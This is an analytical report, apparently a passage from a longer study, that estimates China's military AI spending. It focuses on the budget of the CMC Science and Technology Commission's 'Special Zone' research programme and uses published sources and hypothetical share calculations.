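The obligations average just under $3 billion a year over about two and a half years. That is six to eight times the $370 million to $440 million a year calculated earlier from the PLA award notices that McFaul and colleagues collected for 2023 and 2024. The ratio reflects differences in disclosure as well as spending, because the United States publishes its unclassified contracts far more fully than China does. Neither country's figure includes classified work, and the American search would miss an AI contract whose description didn't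 use the search term.

The 2021 claim of parity therefore can't describe current spending. The US request for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026 was about four to eight times the amount analysts had counted for such systems in 2020, and there is no comparable figure for China.

### No newer figure for the PLA

There appears to be no estimate of total PLA spending on AI from 2025 or 2026 that has a published method. CSET's recent procurement studies do not estimate the total, and the March 2026 range covers all military research, not just AI.

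If equipment still takes 42.4 percent of the official budget, as it did in 2024, the 2026 equipment budget is about $117 billion. Applying the old AI share of 1.9 percent would give $2.2 billion. That share dates from 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT, and such shares can change quickly. Acharya and Arnold found that the value of AI-related grants from China's main funder of basic research roughly doubled between 2014 and 2018.

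## The Special Zone's budget and share

Some of the research money missing from award notices goes through the Special Zone, the military research programme linked to the CMC Science and Technology Commission. Nobody can currently calculate the programme's share of China's military AI spending, because neither its total budget nor the portion spent on AI has turned up in public sources. Chinese company filings and university notices may contain figures for single projects, but those would not add up to a total.

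### How the programme works

Marcus Clay, an analyst at the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, wrote in *The PLA's New Push for Military Technology Innovation* (The Diplomat, October 2020) that the Special Zone "appears to be" a research funding programme sponsored by the Commission's Science and Technology Innovation Bureau. The National Defense Rapid Response Small Group manages it, with staff from the CMC and the Shenzhen city government. These arrangements may have changed since the article was published.

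Clay gives no founding date but writes that the programme has been a crucial part of the Commission's work since 2018. The programme probably began between 2016, when the Commission became a separate body directly under the CMC, and 2018.

The Special Zone is meant to bring civilian researchers and resources into defence projects, which is also one of the Commission's general duties. *Priorities, Policies, and Budgets for China's Defense Modernization*, Cheung's (2023) testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress, lists those duties as managing defence research strategically, promoting home-grown innovation and promoting military-civil fusion. Military-civil fusion is the policy of sharing technology and resources between the civilian economy and the military. Cheung notes that the Commission has been compared to DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, though Clay thinks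 it lacks DARPA's vision and research ability. The comparison is about the Commission's role, so DARPA's budget can't be used to estimate the Special Zone's.

In April 2020, the Special Zone invited proposals for "Spark Topics". They had to be innovative, meet basic standards of research integrity and have "disruptive potential". An idea had that potential if it could win China a technological lead, had key military applications or could revolutionize forms of combat. An office in Beijing's Haidian district routinely accepted submissions. Clay does not report who judged the proposals, how many received money or how much a successful applicant could get.

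Clay also doesn't list the programme's research themes, so it is unclear how many of them concern AI. The evidence about the Commission itself is better. On 12 September 2020 it held its first open day for defence technology ideas, where 44 people from universities, research institutes and companies met its leaders. The Commission gave priority to "intelligent military technologies" when choosing participants, but also to younger researchers, companies from outside the defence industry and new weapon concepts. It had accepted 755 ideas from the public beforehand, but these were submissions rather than funded projects, and nobody signed contracts at the event.

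The Special Zone probably covers more than AI. Cheung notes that the national five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 named AI as one of seven fields for joint civil-military development, along with maritime, space and cyber technology, biotechnology, new energy and quantum technology. If the Special Zone covers a similar range, much of its budget goes to fields other than AI.

### The missing budget

Clay gives no amount for the Special Zone. Cheung's testimony answers a direct question about the budget for new weapons research but does not mention the programme. According to Cheung, China publishes no budget for defence R&D. The official name for this money is "defence scientific research and experiment funds" (国防科研试验经费).

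The budgets of individual ministries don't show the Special Zone's funding either. CSET's *Cabinet-Level Departments* reports that 24 of China's 26 cabinet-level departments had public budgets for 2019, totalling 1.1 trillion yuan ($160 billion). The two exceptions were the Ministry of National Defense and the Ministry of State Security. Even if the defence ministry published its budget, the Special Zone might not be in it, because the programme belongs to the CMC, which is separate from the cabinet. CSET could not tell whether any ministry also had a secret budget.

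Secrecy may not be the only reason that no figure is known. Cheung told the commission that scholars and policy researchers have covered Chinese defence research poorly, so a figure could exist in a Chinese document that no foreign analyst has noticed. The programme's varying English names make such a figure easier to miss. Clay calls it the "National Defense S&T Special Innovation Zone", for example, and a search for one English name won't necessarily find the others. The Chinese name, 国防科技创新特区, is a more reliable search term.

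If a figure for the Special Zone's budget is published, readers will need to know what it covers and for which years. Cheung describes five-year plans as a key way for Chinese agencies to secure long-term funding, and both the PLA and its weapons-development system have such plans. A reported 1 billion yuan for the Special Zone could therefore be the total for a single year or for five years at 200 million a year. It could also cover just one research theme or one call for proposals.

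### What single projects can show

Researchers often name their grants at the end of a paper. *Multi-Target Coordinated Search Algorithm for Swarm Robotics Considering Practical Constraints*, which is about groups of robots that search for several targets together, acknowledges support from a different defence programme, the National Defense Basic Research Program of China, under grant JCKY2019403D006. It also acknowledges a youth project of Hunan province's education department, a university's start-up money for new researchers and a project of an engineering research centre. The defence grant's number suggests a date of 2019. The acknowledgement doesn't give any amounts or show how much of the work each source paid for.

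A paper that acknowledged a Special Zone grant could link the programme to a research group, a subject and perhaps a year. But the number of such papers would be a poor measure of the money, because one grant can lead to ten papers, while a sensitive project may lead to none that can be published. If the Special Zone numbered its grants in sequence, the highest number found would suggest a rough minimum for how many it had awarded. An analyst would still need the average grant size to estimate the budget.

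Announcements by universities and companies are more useful when they state the value of an award, but these values are easy to add up wrongly. Suppose a university announces a Special Zone award of 6 million yuan over three years, and a company reports receiving 2 million yuan as the university's partner. If the company's money is part of the university's award, the total is 6 million yuan, not 8 million, or an average of 2 million a year. Institutions are also more likely to publicise large awards than small ones, so an average award size calculated from announcements would probably be too high.

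A defence grant for AI research may also come from outside the Special Zone. On 6 July 2018 SASTIND, the state agency that oversees the defence industry, invited universities and research institutes to apply for grants for basic research of interest to the PLA. The attached guidelines, *Project to Strengthen Development of the Defense Technology Industry* (2018), included machine learning and human-computer interaction. Either SASTIND or the Special Zone could therefore have funded a university's defence-funded machine-learning project.

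Around the time of the Spark Topics call, the CMC Equipment Development Department added a "Rapid Support" section for project proposals to the PLA's weapons procurement website, which it runs. One of the section's two categories was for converting technology, especially from civilian to military use. This resembles the Special Zone's work, but Clay could not establish whether the two initiatives were directly related. If they are separate, counting Rapid Support awards as Special Zone money would overstate the Special Zone's budget.

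### What a share would require

The Special Zone's share of military AI research depends on three amounts:

Share = (Special Zone budget × fraction spent on AI) ÷ total military AI R&D

All three figures have to cover the same year. The first two are unknown, and the only estimate of the third is Acharya and Arnold's very uncertain one for 2018, which has an upper limit of $2.7 billion.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the Special Zone spent 1 billion yuan (about $145 million) in 2018. If all of it went to AI, it would be about 5 percent of $2.7 billion, and if a fifth did, about 1 percent. Because $2.7 billion is an upper limit, both shares are minimums. The table repeats the calculation with the lower totals for 2018 from the previous section.

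| Total military AI research in 2018 | Share if all 1 billion yuan goes to AI | Share if a fifth goes to AI |
|---|---|---|
| $2.7 billion | 5 percent | 1 percent |
| $770 million | 19 percent | 4 percent |
| $270 million | 54 percent | 11 percent |
| $77 million | Impossible | 38 percent |

One combination is impossible because it implies that the Special Zone spent nearly twice as much on AI research as the whole military. Even if the military's total stayed unknown, an actual figure for the programme's AI spending would set a minimum for that total and might rule out some of the lowest estimates.

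#### A later year

A Special Zone budget from after 2018 would have to be compared with a newer total. Cheung offers a rough way to estimate one from Sun and Cao's data for 2011. That year, 71 central government agencies accounted for 44 percent of the central government's science and technology spending. Cheung attributes the other 56 percent, about 110 billion yuan, to eight security-related bodies that did not disclose their spending. This was equal to 18 percent of the 2011 defence budget of 601 billion yuan. Some of the eight, such as the Ministry of State Security, are not part of the military, and Cheung puts defence R&D at around 15 percent of the official defence budget.

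Even 15 percent may be too high, because not all science spending is R&D. According to Acharya and Arnold, Sun and Cao counted only 57.5 percent of the undisclosed money as R&D. That share of 110 billion yuan is about 63 billion, or a little over 10 percent of the 2011 defence budget.

Applying 10 to 15 percent to the 2026 defence budget gives about 190 billion to 290 billion yuan of defence R&D ($28 billion to $42 billion). If 1 to 10 percent of that goes to AI, as Acharya and Arnold assumed for 2018, military AI research comes to 1.9 billion to 29 billion yuan. A Special Zone that spent 1 billion yuan on AI in 2026 would account for 3 to 52 percent of the total. The calculation also depends on a ratio from 2011 still holding.

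#### Whether the total includes the Special Zone

Dividing the Special Zone's budget by the $2.7 billion estimate gives a meaningful share only if the estimate includes the Zone's money, which is uncertain. Acharya and Arnold based the estimate on the government's science budget, but a programme run by a CMC body could get its money from the defence budget instead.

Cheung names SASTIND, subsidies for defence firms and special development plans as the channels for R&D money outside the defence budget. One such plan is the 995 programme, which China created after the United States bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Cheung does not name the CMC Science and Technology Commission as a channel, but thinks that the PLA and SASTIND together received most of the undisclosed science money in 2011. Some of that money could therefore have reached a programme like the Special Zone.

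If Shenzhen contributes money as well as staff, which Clay does not report, part of the Special Zone's budget could come from local science spending. That would support Acharya and Arnold's decision to include some unexplained local money in their estimate.

#### The equipment estimate

The $1.6 billion estimate is the wrong denominator for the Special Zone's share because it covers equipment purchases. The Special Zone awards research grants, and the equipment budget leaves out most R&D funding. *Harnessed Lightning* does not list the Special Zone among the leading buyers.

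The hypothetical $145 million would be 9 percent of $1.6 billion, but the first figure covers research grants and the second covers equipment purchases. If a grant led to a drone that the PLA later bought, the equipment total would include the purchase but not the grant. Calculating the Special Zone's share of all military AI spending requires a total that includes both research and equipment. The hypothetical $145 million would be 3 to 8 percent of the combined range from the two CSET estimates, $1.9 billion to $4.3 billion.
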